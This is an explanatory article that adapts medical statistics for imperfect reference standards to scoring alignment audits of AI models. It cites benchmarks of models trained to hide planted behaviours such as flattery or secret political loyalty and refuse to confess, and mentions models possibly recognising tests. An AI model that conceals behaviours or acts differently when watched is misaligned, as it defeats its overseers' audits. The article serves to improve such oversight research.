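# Judging AI Audits Without Certain Truth: Imperfect Reference Standards in Medical Testing and What Carries Over

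## Measuring a test's accuracy when the truth is uncertain

Researchers measure the accuracy of a new medical test by giving it to patients, using another method to determine which of them have the disease, and counting how often the two results agree. The other method is usually an older test, which is sometimes wrong too. Medical statisticians have been developing ways to handle this problem for more than forty years. People who audit AI models for hidden or unintended behaviour have a similar problem. They need to know how far to trust their auditing methods, but nobody knows for certain what causes most of the odd things that models do.

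### One malaria test, two references

Clinics in much of sub-Saharan Africa confirm malaria by looking for parasites in a blood film under a microscope. A newer rapid test needs no laboratory and detects a parasite protein in a drop of blood. Batwala, Magnussen and Nuwaha (2010), in *Are rapid diagnostic tests more accurate in diagnosis of plasmodium falciparum malaria*, compared the two at six rural health centres in Uganda, with 300 patients who had a fever or had recently had one. Their published percentages and totals yield these four counts, with an expert microscopist's reading as the reference:

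| | Microscopy positive | Microscopy negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test positive | 46 | 64 |
| Rapid test negative | 1 | 189 |

*STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting accuracy studies (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), provides the standard vocabulary for such a table. The rapid test is the *index test*, the one under evaluation. Microscopy is the *reference standard*, the best available way of deciding who has the condition. A *gold standard* would be a reference standard that makes no errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 46 of 47, or 97.9%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative, here 189 of 253, or 74.7%. *Prevalence* is the share of all patients who have the condition, 15.7% according to microscopy. A common summary, *Youden's J*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect test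 and 0 for an uninformative one, which comes out positive equally often in people with and without the condition. The rapid test's J is 0.73.

On these figures, the rapid test gives a false alarm in a quarter of the patients who do not have malaria. The Ugandan team also tested every sample by polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a laboratory method that copies and detects the parasite's DNA. Against PCR, the same 300 rapid test results give a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 86.3%, and the prevalence nearly doubles to 29.7%. Microscopy had found only 41 of the 89 infections that PCR found. Combining the reported counts shows that 40 of the 64 patients with supposed false alarms had parasite DNA in their blood, so the rapid test had correctly detected infections that microscopy missed.

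Whether PCR is the better reference depends on whether the goal is to detect infection or to find the cause of the illness that brought the patient in. Batwala and colleagues note that people with few parasites run a lower risk of severe malaria, and a patient can carry some parasites while having a fever from another cause.

Such mistakes can lead researchers to discard good tests. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013), in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, describe a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Its specificity against bacterial culture was 73.1%, and researchers discarded it. Culture misses many infections, and Lim and colleagues argue that the test was a good one.

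### When two tests make the same mistakes

A poor reference can also make a new test look more accurate than it is. This depends largely on whether the two err on the same patients. Two tests are *conditionally independent* if, among patients with the same true disease status, an error by one gives no information about whether the other errs.

Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, imagined a new typhoid test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, used in a population where 20% have the disease. Blood culture, the usual reference, gives practically no false positives but misses about half of all cases. If the two tests' errors are independent, comparing the new test with culture gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82.2%. The sensitivity is correct because the new test is as likely to detect the cases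 culture misses as the cases culture finds. The specificity is too low because sick patients with a negative culture are counted as healthy. If the new test instead tends to miss the same patients as culture does, the comparison can give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 84%. An investigator cannot tell from the two-by-two table alone which of these situations produced it.

A study in Ethiopia seems to show how shared errors can make a test look more accurate than it is. In *Diagnostic performance of NxTek™ Eliminate Malaria-Pf test*, Biruksew, Demeke and colleagues (2023) examined 994 schoolchildren without symptoms. Their rapid test caught all 15 infections that microscopy found, a sensitivity of 100%, but only 22 of the 45 that PCR found, or 49%. If the rapid test's errors were independent of microscopy's, it should have caught only about 7 of those 15. Both methods probably catch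 heavy infections and miss light ones because they need a certain density of parasites to detect an infection.

### From patients to candidate causes

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviours and their causes. The auditor, who may be a person or an AI agent, can converse with the model or use tools that read its internal activity. To find out which tools help, researchers have mostly relied on planted behaviours, which they train into a model on purpose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they know what an audit should find.

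A natural behaviour is one that nobody planted, so investigators have to work out its cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of these behaviours. In one, Google's Gemma 3 model explained a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers that a function returns. When the investigators renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, which suggests that the familiar names had misled the model.

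An auditing method's scores on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. In medicine, Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and the patients. In early evidence from AI, Karvonen and colleagues got no benefit on natural behaviours from three kinds of tool that had helped auditors with planted ones. Auditing methods therefore need to be scored on natural behaviours too, even though the reference there is uncertain.

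Nobody appears to have applied medicine's whole toolkit to AI audits, so how the medical terms carry over is a matter of argument. The least obvious step is deciding what corresponds to the patient. A pair of one behaviour and one *candidate cause*, a proposed explanation of that behaviour, works better than treating the model as the patient and a hidden problem as the disease. This is because an audit of a natural behaviour usually starts from something odd that the model has already done, and the auditor adds a claim about why. For example, "misstates the range" and "the parameter names misled it" form one such pair. The pair has the condition if the candidate cause really drives the behaviour. The index test is the auditing method, which accepts or rejects the candidate, and the reference is whatever else established the cause, such as an experiment or a separate investigation.

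Sensitivity is then the share of real causes that the auditing method accepts, and specificity is the share of false ones that it rejects. Prevalence is the share of candidates that are real causes. The assumption of conditional independence also carries over, but it will often fail. If an AI agent conducts the audit and a similar AI model helped to establish the reference, both may accept the same plausible but false explanation.

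The fit is imperfect in two ways. First, several pairs can come from one behaviour, so a hundred pairs drawn from ten behaviours provide less information than a hundred unrelated patients. Second, causes vary in strength, so Karvonen and colleagues had to set cut-offs. They count a claim that a prompt edit matters as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Doctors set cut-offs too, but there is less agreement in audits on where to set them.

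### Three things called a cause

People who ask why a model did something may be asking about its training, the prompt or a motive, meaning a goal or something like a belief inside the model that steers its answer. Karvonen and colleagues recount a case from earlier research in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The explanation was malformed training data used in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. Someone could also ask which words in the prompt set off the Russian, since most English prompts did not. Or they could ask about a motive, such as whether the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker and was trying to oblige. All of these explanations could be true at once, much as a mosquito bite, a parasite and an immune reaction can all explain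 one fever.

But they need different references. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) advises that a reference should diagnose the same condition as the index test, and the malaria case shows what happens when infection is used as the reference for illness. Editing a prompt and rerunning the model is a strong reference for claims about the prompt, but it cannot show which training examples or rewards made the model sensitive to those words. Karvonen and colleagues likewise exclude internal computation and training data from what they mean by an explanation. Suppose an auditor reports that Gemma's mistake comes from tutorials in its training data that use "max" and "min" in one conventional way. The renaming experiment cannot confirm this, because it tests a claim about the prompt, and its result fits many other explanations involving training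 equally well.

Motives are the hardest of the three. Developers sometimes want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. They use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to investigate such questions, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that there is no known ground truth to check the tools against. An auditing method's score on prompt features is at best indirect evidence about how it handles motives.

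### Reference error, grading error and false candidates

An auditing method can score lower than it deserves for two reasons. *Reference error* is a mistake in what the reference gives as the cause. *Grading error* is a mistake in deciding whether the audit's report matches the reference. With planted behaviours, reference error is small, but grading error remains. For example, one of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built gives only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. If an auditor reports that the model "flatters scientists", the grader must decide whether that counts as a match. In their benchmark, the grader is an LLM judge, a language model that researchers use to label or score other models' outputs or reports.

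In medicine, Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, also separate faults in a reference from mistakes by the people who interpret its results. For example, two specialists may read the same recording of brain activity differently. In Omurtag and Fenton's equations, misreadings can lower a good test's measured accuracy even when the reference is flawless.

Grading error and errors in the reference need different remedies. An evaluator can estimate grading error by having several careful people regrade a sample of reports, but regrading does not correct a reference that names the wrong cause. If the auditor only has to accept or reject a stated candidate cause, the grader has almost nothing to interpret. But the auditor then doesn't have to come up with the candidate, which may be half the job in a real audit.

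Stated candidates also reveal a gap in how researchers usually score audits. In the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent finishes with ten predictions and succeeds if any of them captures the planted behaviour, with no penalty for wrong predictions. Its success rate resembles a sensitivity reported without a specificity. An agent that had the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The real agent has no such list, but it can still guess at common faults. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that some tools produce output that suggests misalignment where there is none, and that agents may then pursue these false leads.

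To measure specificity, an evaluator needs candidate causes known to be false. A hospital gets the equivalent without looking for it, because many people with a fever turn out not to have malaria. In an AI audit, somebody has to propose each false explanation, and the reference has to rule it out, not just fail to confirm it.

The false candidates also have to be believable. Bossuyt and colleagues caution that a study whose disease-free participants are all healthy volunteers may misjudge how a test performs in the clinic, where people without the disease are ill with something else. Likewise, rejecting absurd explanations is very little evidence that an auditing method is accurate. Karvonen and colleagues have a good source of believable false explanations in the edits that their investigating agent tried because they looked promising, but that made little or no difference.

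Whoever assembles the candidate causes also sets the prevalence, the share of candidates that are real causes, which affects how likely an accepted candidate is to be real. If half of the candidates are real, 89% of those accepted by an auditing method with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% are real. If one in ten is real, which seems closer to an open-ended investigation, the figure falls to 47%.

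### The methods medicine has to offer

*Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2007) sorts the available methods into four groups, and *A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2009) uses the same groups. When the reference is acceptable but some patients never received it, analysts fill in or adjust for the missing results. When the reference is imperfect but has documented error rates, they use a formula to correct the measured accuracy. When there are several imperfect tests, they combine them into a reference using a fixed rule, the consensus of a panel, or latent class analysis, a statistical model that treats the truth as unobserved and infers each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the tests. When no acceptable reference exists, they stop trying to estimate sensitivity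 and specificity and check whether the test's results are consistent with other facts, such as later illness or response to treatment.

The 2019 update by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues covered 209 articles and kept four groups, but widened the last into a mixed class that also includes studies of simple agreement between tests. The review found 51 statistical methods for missing reference results but only seven for correcting an imperfect reference, and few of these methods had reached published clinical use. Reporting also lags, so Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, still ask that accuracy studies state when their reference is imperfect and what they did about it.

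Rutjes and colleagues consider it worthwhile to repair the reference when a study departs only slightly from the ideal, for instance because the size and type of the reference's errors are well documented. Where no acceptable reference exists, they consider it less fruitful to keep using accuracy figures at all. By that advice, claims about features of a prompt are good candidates for the repair methods, since anyone who can run the model can test them. Claims about motives are much poorer candidates, and claims about training data probably fall somewhere between, depending on whether anyone can afford to retrain the model to check them.

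## Correcting for a reference whose error rates are known

If evaluators know how often a reference is wrong, they can correct the index test's score for the reference's errors. The calculation is short, but the usual version assumes that the two tests err independently.

### How reference errors change a score

Suppose that an auditing method and a reference each judge the same 1,000 candidate causes, of which 300 are real, a prevalence of 0.30. The auditing method has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The reference has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, so it misses 90 of the real causes and wrongly accepts 35 of the 700 false ones. If the errors are conditionally independent, these are the counts to expect on average:

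| | Reference accepts | Reference rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Real cause, auditing method accepts | 168 | 72 |
| Real cause, auditing method rejects | 42 | 18 |
| False cause, auditing method accepts | 3.5 | 66.5 |
| False cause, auditing method rejects | 31.5 | 598.5 |

An evaluator can't see which causes are real, so the first and third rows merge, and so do the second and fourth. The reference accepts 245 candidates, and the auditing method accepts 171.5 of those, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.70, although its true sensitivity is 0.80. The reference rejects 755, and the auditing method rejects 616.5 of those, so its apparent specificity is 0.82, although its true specificity is 0.90.

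To put this in general terms, write Se and Sp for the auditing method's true sensitivity and specificity. Let A be the share of the reference's acceptances that are correct (210 of 245, or 0.86) and B the share of its rejections that are correct (665 of 755, or 0.88). Then:

apparent sensitivity = A × Se + (1 − A) × (1 − Sp)

apparent specificity = B × Sp + (1 − B) × (1 − Se)

The first line describes the candidates that the reference accepts, which are a mixture of real and false ones. Most are real, and the auditing method accepts those at its usual rate, Se. The rest are false, and it accepts those only at its false-positive rate. Adding the two lines and subtracting 1 shows that the apparent Youden's J is the true J multiplied by (A + B − 1). That factor lies between 0 and 1 for any reference that is informative but imperfect. Independent errors therefore always make an informative test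 look less informative than it is, because the evaluation counts the reference's mistakes as errors by the index test. In the example, J falls from 0.70 to 0.52.

The damage also depends on prevalence, because A and B do. If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates were real, false acceptances would make up a larger share of everything the reference accepts, and the same auditing method would have an apparent sensitivity of 0.53. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives a similar example for machine classifiers. A classifier that is right on 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases is judged against a reference that is right on 90% of each. If one case in ten is truly positive, the classifier's apparent sensitivity is 50%.

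### Reversing the distortion

The correction starts from quantities that the evaluator can observe. Let P(T+,R+) be the share of all candidates that both the index test and the reference accept, P(T+) the share that the index test accepts, and P(R+) the share that the reference accepts. SeR and SpR are the reference's known sensitivity and specificity, and π is the unknown prevalence. Under conditional independence:

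P(T+,R+) = π × Se × SeR + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − SpR)

P(T+) = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Multiplying the second equation by (1 − SpR) and subtracting it from the first removes the false candidates altogether. What remains is π × Se × (SeR + SpR − 1). In the same way, P(R+) − (1 − SpR) works out as π × (SeR + SpR − 1). Dividing one by the other leaves Se:

Se = [P(T+,R+) − (1 − SpR) × P(T+)] / [P(R+) − (1 − SpR)]

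The same steps applied to rejections give the specificity:

Sp = [P(T−,R−) − (1 − SeR) × P(T−)] / [P(R−) − (1 − SeR)]

In the example, the sensitivity is (0.1715 − 0.05 × 0.310) / (0.245 − 0.05), which is 0.156 / 0.195, or 0.80. The specificity is (0.6165 − 0.30 × 0.690) / (0.755 − 0.30), or 0.90. Both match the true values exactly. The evaluator did not need to know the prevalence, but can calculate it by dividing 0.195 by the reference's J of 0.65, which gives 0.30. This last calculation is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

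Gart and Buck published a correction of this kind in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published one in 1981. The formulas look different, but *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance* (Umemneku Chikere, 2020) reduces one to the other line by line, so they are the same method.

Brenner's 1996 method combines the same inputs differently. In the version Umemneku Chikere gives for independent errors, the formula for "corrected" sensitivity has the same form as the equation for apparent sensitivity above, but with the apparent figures in place of the true ones, so it seems to apply the reference's errors a second time instead of removing them. In the example, it moves the score from 0.70/0.82 to 0.61/0.77, further from the truth.

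### When the two tests share errors

Now suppose the auditing method and the reference tend to make the same mistakes. Covariance measures how much more often two events happen together than they would if they were independent. With a covariance of 0.10 among the real causes, the method and the reference jointly accept 66% of them, instead of the 56% expected under independence. With a covariance of 0.03 among the false causes, they jointly accept 3.5% instead of 0.5%.

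Both tests are as accurate as before, but their errors now overlap more. The auditing method misses 48 of the 90 real causes that the reference misses, up from 18, and accepts 24.5 of the 35 false causes that the reference accepts, up from 3.5. The evaluator sees only that the two agree, so each of these shared errors counts as a success. The apparent specificity rises to 0.88 and the apparent sensitivity to 0.91, which is now higher than the true sensitivity.

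The correction makes the estimates worse. It assumes that the reference's mistakes lowered the auditing method's measured accuracy, and it raises the estimates to compensate, although most of that reduction never occurred. The corrected sensitivity is 1.06 and the corrected specificity is 1.01, which are both impossible because neither can exceed 1.

An evaluator can see that an impossible answer is wrong, but with half as much covariance the correction gives a believable answer that is still wrong. The apparent sensitivity is then 0.80, which happens to be almost exactly right, and the apparent specificity is 0.85. The correction raises them to 0.93 and 0.96, both of which are too high. In general, the corrected sensitivity is too high by the average covariance across all candidates, divided by the product of the prevalence and the reference's J. When real causes are rare, even a small covariance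 produces a large error.

Deneef had shown by 1987 that the bias can go in either direction (recounted in Obradović, 2022, *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*). In practice, nobody can directly measure how strongly two tests' errors are correlated, because the correlation is defined among people with the same true disease status, and nobody observes that status.

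Brenner also proposed formulas for positively correlated errors, but they don't include the strength of the correlation, so they can't adjust for it. In the example with covariances of 0.10 and 0.03, the formulas as given by Umemneku Chikere yield a sensitivity of 1.24, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

Dental AI is a real case where shared errors are likely. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of software that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was either a person's reading of the same image that the software analyzed or something the reviewers could not determine. A single digital X-ray view shows only about 27% of the lesions confirmed by tissue examination, so the person and the software can easily miss the same ones. One commercial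 product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against the consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% against a three-dimensional scan read blind. Other differences between the two evaluations could explain part of that gap, and the scan itself misses some lesions. Alkhattab and Bokhary do not claim that every such study overstates accuracy, because the direction of the bias depends on how the errors overlap, which cannot be determined from the studies.

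An audit would be in the same position if the auditing agent and the people establishing the reference worked from the same transcripts. Both would miss a cause that left no trace in the transcripts.

### How the corrections perform in simulations and on patients

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared the Staquet and Brenner formulas with each other and with no correction. They simulated studies in which they set the truth, using 200 random samples at sizes from 50 to 1,000. The prevalence was 0.30 and the errors were independent. In one scenario, the reference (0.90/0.90) was better than the index test (0.80/0.70). In another, these values were swapped, and in a third, both tests were 0.90/0.90.

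The Staquet formula came close to the true values in all three, although it needed more than 200 participants when the index test was better than the reference. Uncorrected sensitivity was too low by more than 0.10 in all three. Brenner's formula also underestimated sensitivity by more than 0.10, and its specificity estimates were less accurate than the uncorrected ones, which fits the algebra above.

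The researchers then varied the prevalence from 0 to 1. The Staquet formula gave stable estimates across most of that range, but below 0.1 or above 0.9 it could give impossible values. At a prevalence of 0.01, the average estimated sensitivity was about five trillion. The formula's denominator there, P(R+) − (1 − SpR), equals the prevalence times the reference's J, so it is close to zero when real cases are very rare, and chance variation in a sample can bring it even closer.

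To test the effect of shared errors, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues set sensitivity and specificity both to 0.80 for the index test and 0.90 for the reference, with a covariance of 0.05 in both groups. Both formulas performed poorly. By the algebra above, that covariance pushes the Staquet sensitivity to 1.01 at a prevalence of 0.30. The researchers suggest latent class models for studies with shared errors or extreme prevalence.

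They also applied the formulas to published patient data. One dataset compared a cell-sample test for precancerous anal lesions with biopsy in 261 patients with HIV. The others compared two fluorescence devices with visual inspection for tooth decay in children, at an early stage and after it had reached the dentine, the layer under the enamel. The results, as sensitivity/specificity, were:

| Index test and condition | Uncorrected | Brenner | Staquet |
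|---|---|---|---|
| Cell sample, anal lesions | 0.65/0.89 | 0.50/0.85 | 0.89/0.96 |
| Laser pen, early decay | 0.69/0.81 | 0.68/0.44 | 0.70/0.04 |
| Camera, early decay | 0.44/0.91 | 0.44/0.65 | 0.45/0.36 |
| Laser pen, decay in dentine | 0.95/0.88 | 0.86/0.87 | 1.04/0.90 |
| Camera, decay in dentine | 1.00/0.90 | 0.91/0.89 | 1.09/0.92 |

The cell sample looks poor or good at finding lesions depending on the formula. The Staquet figure of 0.89 is more credible if the errors of the cell sample and the biopsy are independent, but it would be too high if both tend to miss small lesions.

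The corrected sensitivity is also less precise than its published 95% confidence interval suggests. That interval, 0.79 to 0.95, is narrower than the one for the uncorrected figure, 0.52 to 0.75. The researchers used a formula that treats the corrected value as a simple proportion, which ignores the uncertainty that the correction adds. A standard approximation applied to the same counts, taking the biopsy's error rates as exact, gives a standard error of about 0.10 for the corrected sensitivity, compared with 0.06 for the uncorrected one. An interval based on that larger standard error would run from about 0.7 to the maximum of 1.

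For early decay, the Staquet formula used a sensitivity of 0.796 for visual inspection, taken from earlier studies. At that rate, inspection would flag about 80% of the teeth if all of them were decayed, but it flagged 351 of 383, or 92%. The formula therefore put the prevalence at 1.2, above the maximum possible value of 1. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The error rates from the earlier studies probably did not apply to these teeth, so the specificity of 0.04 for the laser pen is not meaningful.

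Audits face the same danger if evaluators measure a reference's error rates on planted behaviours and then apply them to natural ones.

### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

Evaluators who cannot defend the assumption of independence can still work out which accuracies are compatible with the data. Economists call this approach partial identification. *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (Emerson, Waikar and colleagues, 2018) derives upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of a test compared with a reference of known accuracy. Obradović proved which bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions.

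BinaxNOW, Abbott's rapid swab test for COVID-19, shows how the bounds work. Abbott compared it with PCR, the reference, in 460 people with recent symptoms. Both tests were positive in 99 people, only PCR in 18, only the rapid test in 5, and neither in 338. The rapid test's apparent sensitivity was therefore 99 of 117, or 84.6%.

Obradović assumes that PCR gives no false positives and detects 90% of infections. The 117 people with a positive PCR then represent 130 infections, 13 of which PCR missed. The rapid test detected 99 of the 117. It may also have detected some of the 13, but no more than 5, because only 5 people with a negative PCR tested positive on it. Its sensitivity therefore lies between 99/130 and 104/130, or 76.2% and 80.0%. The apparent sensitivity of 99/117, or 84.6%, is too high regardless of how many infections both tests missed.

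Assuming independence would have given the wrong answer here. Because PCR gives no false positives, the Staquet formula leaves the sensitivity at 84.6%. That would require the rapid test to have caught 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed, but it can have caught at most 5. The formula also gives a specificity of 1.02, which is impossible and another sign that the assumptions don't fit. *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* makes the more general point that, for a given set of results, independence is possible only within a limited range of prevalences. An evaluator can therefore sometimes rule out independence, even with no way to confirm it.

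An evaluator who knows something about how the errors overlap can narrow the bounds. Obradović defines one such assumption, a "tendency to wrongly agree", as the index test making the same error at least half the time when the reference errs. This is plausible for two COVID-19 tests that use swabs from the same place, since a swab that picked up no virus will probably cause both to miss the infection. In an independent study of 877 people without symptoms, the assumption lowers the upper bound on BinaxNOW's sensitivity from 71.2% to 66.9% and leaves the lower bound at 61.9%.

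Bounds can also be used when the reference's error rates are known only roughly. The evaluator calculates the bounds for every plausible pair of rates and reports the full range they cover. For example, if PCR's sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, BinaxNOW's sensitivity in the company's study could be anywhere from 68% to 84%.

This approach loses precision, and it loses a lot when the reference is weaker. In the auditing example with strongly shared errors, where the true sensitivity is 0.80 and the true specificity is 0.90, the bounds run from 0.63 to 0.99 for sensitivity and from 0.83 to 0.98 for specificity. The two rise together because the auditing method accepts 310 candidates in total, so the more of them are real, the fewer are false. These ranges are too wide to distinguish a mediocre auditing method from an almost perfect one. If the evaluator can justify assuming that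 the method and the reference tend to make the same errors on both real and false causes, the upper bounds drop to 0.83 for sensitivity and 0.91 for specificity. That is enough to show that the apparent sensitivity of 0.91 is too high, but the range for sensitivity is still 21 percentage points wide.

Testing more candidates will not shrink these ranges, because they come from the reference's errors and not from chance. The width of the range for sensitivity is at most the number of candidates the reference gets wrong divided by the number of real causes. In this example, that is 125/300, or about 42 percentage points. A reference that missed 15 real causes instead of 90 and accepted 7 false ones instead of 35 would reduce this maximum to about 7 points. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by establishing the causes of a few behaviours thoroughly than by checking many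 behaviours quickly.

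## Estimating accuracy when no reference is trusted

The correction formulas and the bounds both require some knowledge of how often the reference is wrong. Latent class analysis avoids this requirement by treating the reference as another fallible test and each case's true status as a hidden (latent) class. The statisticians Erosheva and Joutard trace the method to work by Lazarsfeld and Henry in 1968 and Goodman in 1974, and describe it as central to statistical work on test accuracy without a gold standard.

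### How agreement reveals accuracy

In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate causes, with conditionally independent errors, the auditing method accepts 31% of the candidates and the reference accepts 24.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would jointly accept about 7.6% of the candidates, but they jointly accept 17.15%. The difference, 0.0956, is the covariance of the two tests across all candidates.

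Under conditional independence, this extra agreement has only one possible source, which is that both tests accept real causes more often than false ones. Youden's J is exactly that difference in acceptance rates, so the covariance depends on the two Js and the prevalence π:

cov(T1,T2) = π(1 − π) × J1 × J2

In the example, this is 0.21 × 0.70 × 0.65, or 0.0956. One covariance can't separate two Js, but a third test makes it possible. Suppose that a third method has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80, so its J is 0.50. Its covariance with the auditing method is 0.0735, and its covariance with the reference is 0.0683. Combining the three covariances cancels J2 and J3:

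J1² = cov(T1,T2) × cov(T1,T3) / [cov(T2,T3) × π(1 − π)]

With a prevalence of 0.30, the right-hand side is 0.49, so J1 is 0.70, which is its true value. A test's estimated accuracy rises when it agrees strongly with the other tests, and the formula scales that agreement by how well the other two agree with each other.

The prevalence comes from agreement among all three tests. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the formula. For each candidate, subtract each test's average result from its actual result (1 for accept, 0 for reject), multiply the three differences together, and average these products over all candidates. Dividing that average by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels all the Js and leaves a number V that depends only on the prevalence:

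V = (1 − 2π) / √[π(1 − π)]

V is zero when half of the candidates are real and grows as real causes become rarer. In the example it is 0.873, which gives a prevalence (π) of 0.30. Each test's sensitivity is its overall acceptance rate plus (1 − π) × J. For the auditing method, this is 0.31 + 0.49 = 0.80.

### Counting unknowns against data

Two tests in one population do not provide enough information to estimate the accuracy of both. Their table has four counts, but only three are independent because the total is fixed. There are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. Very different accuracies can therefore produce the same table. In the example, an auditing method with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, judged against the flawed reference, gives the same four counts as one with 0.70 and 0.82 judged against a perfect reference.

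Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set out the count for other designs. With R tests, there are 2^R possible patterns of results, which provide 2^R − 1 data points per population:

| Design | Data points | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |
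| Two tests, two populations, same accuracy in both | 6 | 6 |
| Two tests, two populations, different accuracy in each | 6 | 10 |

Having enough data points is necessary but does not guarantee a unique answer, because every solution has a mirror image in which "real" and "false" are swapped. A prevalence of 0.70, with an auditing method of sensitivity 0.10 and specificity 0.20, fits the example's data just as well. Analysts discard the mirror image by assuming that the tests do better than chance. That assumption is usually safe for a medical test, but less so for a set of AI judges that all rate a neat false explanation above a messy true one.

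### Two tests in two populations

Three separate tests are often hard to find. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two are enough if researchers apply both to two populations. The prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the tests' errors must be conditionally independent.

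The first condition is needed because a test's acceptance rate differs between the populations by the difference in prevalence multiplied by the test's J. If the prevalences are equal, the acceptance rates are equal too, and the second population adds no new information.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. Using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium, they estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%. They also estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Bacterial cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients from the same sanatorium study, and the two tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The agreement is good, but the case was easy because the tests were very accurate and the populations very different. The assumption that the tests err independently is also questionable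 here. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests could both miss a patient whose immune system responds weakly.

The method can also give very imprecise estimates. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, describes an application to 411 American criminal trials for which researchers had both the jury's verdict and the judge's. The analysis used burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. The estimated rate at which judges would convict innocent defendants was zero, but its standard error was 0.40, so the data provide almost no information about that rate.

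Constant accuracy across populations is often the hardest condition to defend. Walter and Irwig give the example of breast cancer screening, where error rates may change with age because breast tissue changes. They also cite a study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, that assumed infections are heavier, and so easier to detect, where the disease is common. Audits could have the same problem. An evaluator could form two populations by taking candidate causes from a skilled investigator and from a careless one, since the skilled investigator's list should contain more real causes. But the false candidates on that list would probably also be more believable, which would lower an auditing method's specificity on it.

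### Fitting the model

With three tests, an analyst can calculate the estimates by hand. Larger designs need a numerical method, which starts from the probability of each pattern of results. Write ti = 1 if test i accepts a candidate and ti = 0 if it rejects it. Under conditional independence:

P(t1, …, tR) = π × ∏ Sei^ti × (1 − Sei)^(1 − ti) + (1 − π) × ∏ (1 − Spi)^ti × Spi^(1 − ti)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying over all the tests. For example, the auditing method and the reference may accept a candidate that the third method rejects. The probability of this pattern is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.0504 from real causes plus 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0028 from false ones, or 0.0532 in total. The *likelihood* is the product of the pattern probabilities for all 1,000 candidates, and the analyst looks for the values of π, Se and Sp that maximize it.

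Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this with a procedure called expectation-maximization. They wanted to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records, and their model also allows answers with more than two categories. Researchers have since used it on labels from crowd workers and AI judges. The procedure starts from a guess, such as the majority verdict on each case, and then repeats two steps:

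1. In the expectation step, the analyst uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each candidate is real. A candidate with the pattern above has a probability of 0.0504 / 0.0532, or 0.95, so it counts as 0.95 of a real cause and 0.05 of a false one.
2. In the maximization step, the analyst recalculates the accuracies as if those fractions were known facts. The auditing method's new sensitivity is the total of the real fractions among the candidates it accepts, divided by the total among all candidates. The new prevalence is the average fraction.

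The new estimates change the probabilities, which change the estimates again, until both stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure can stop at a peak that is not the highest, so analysts often run it from several starting points.

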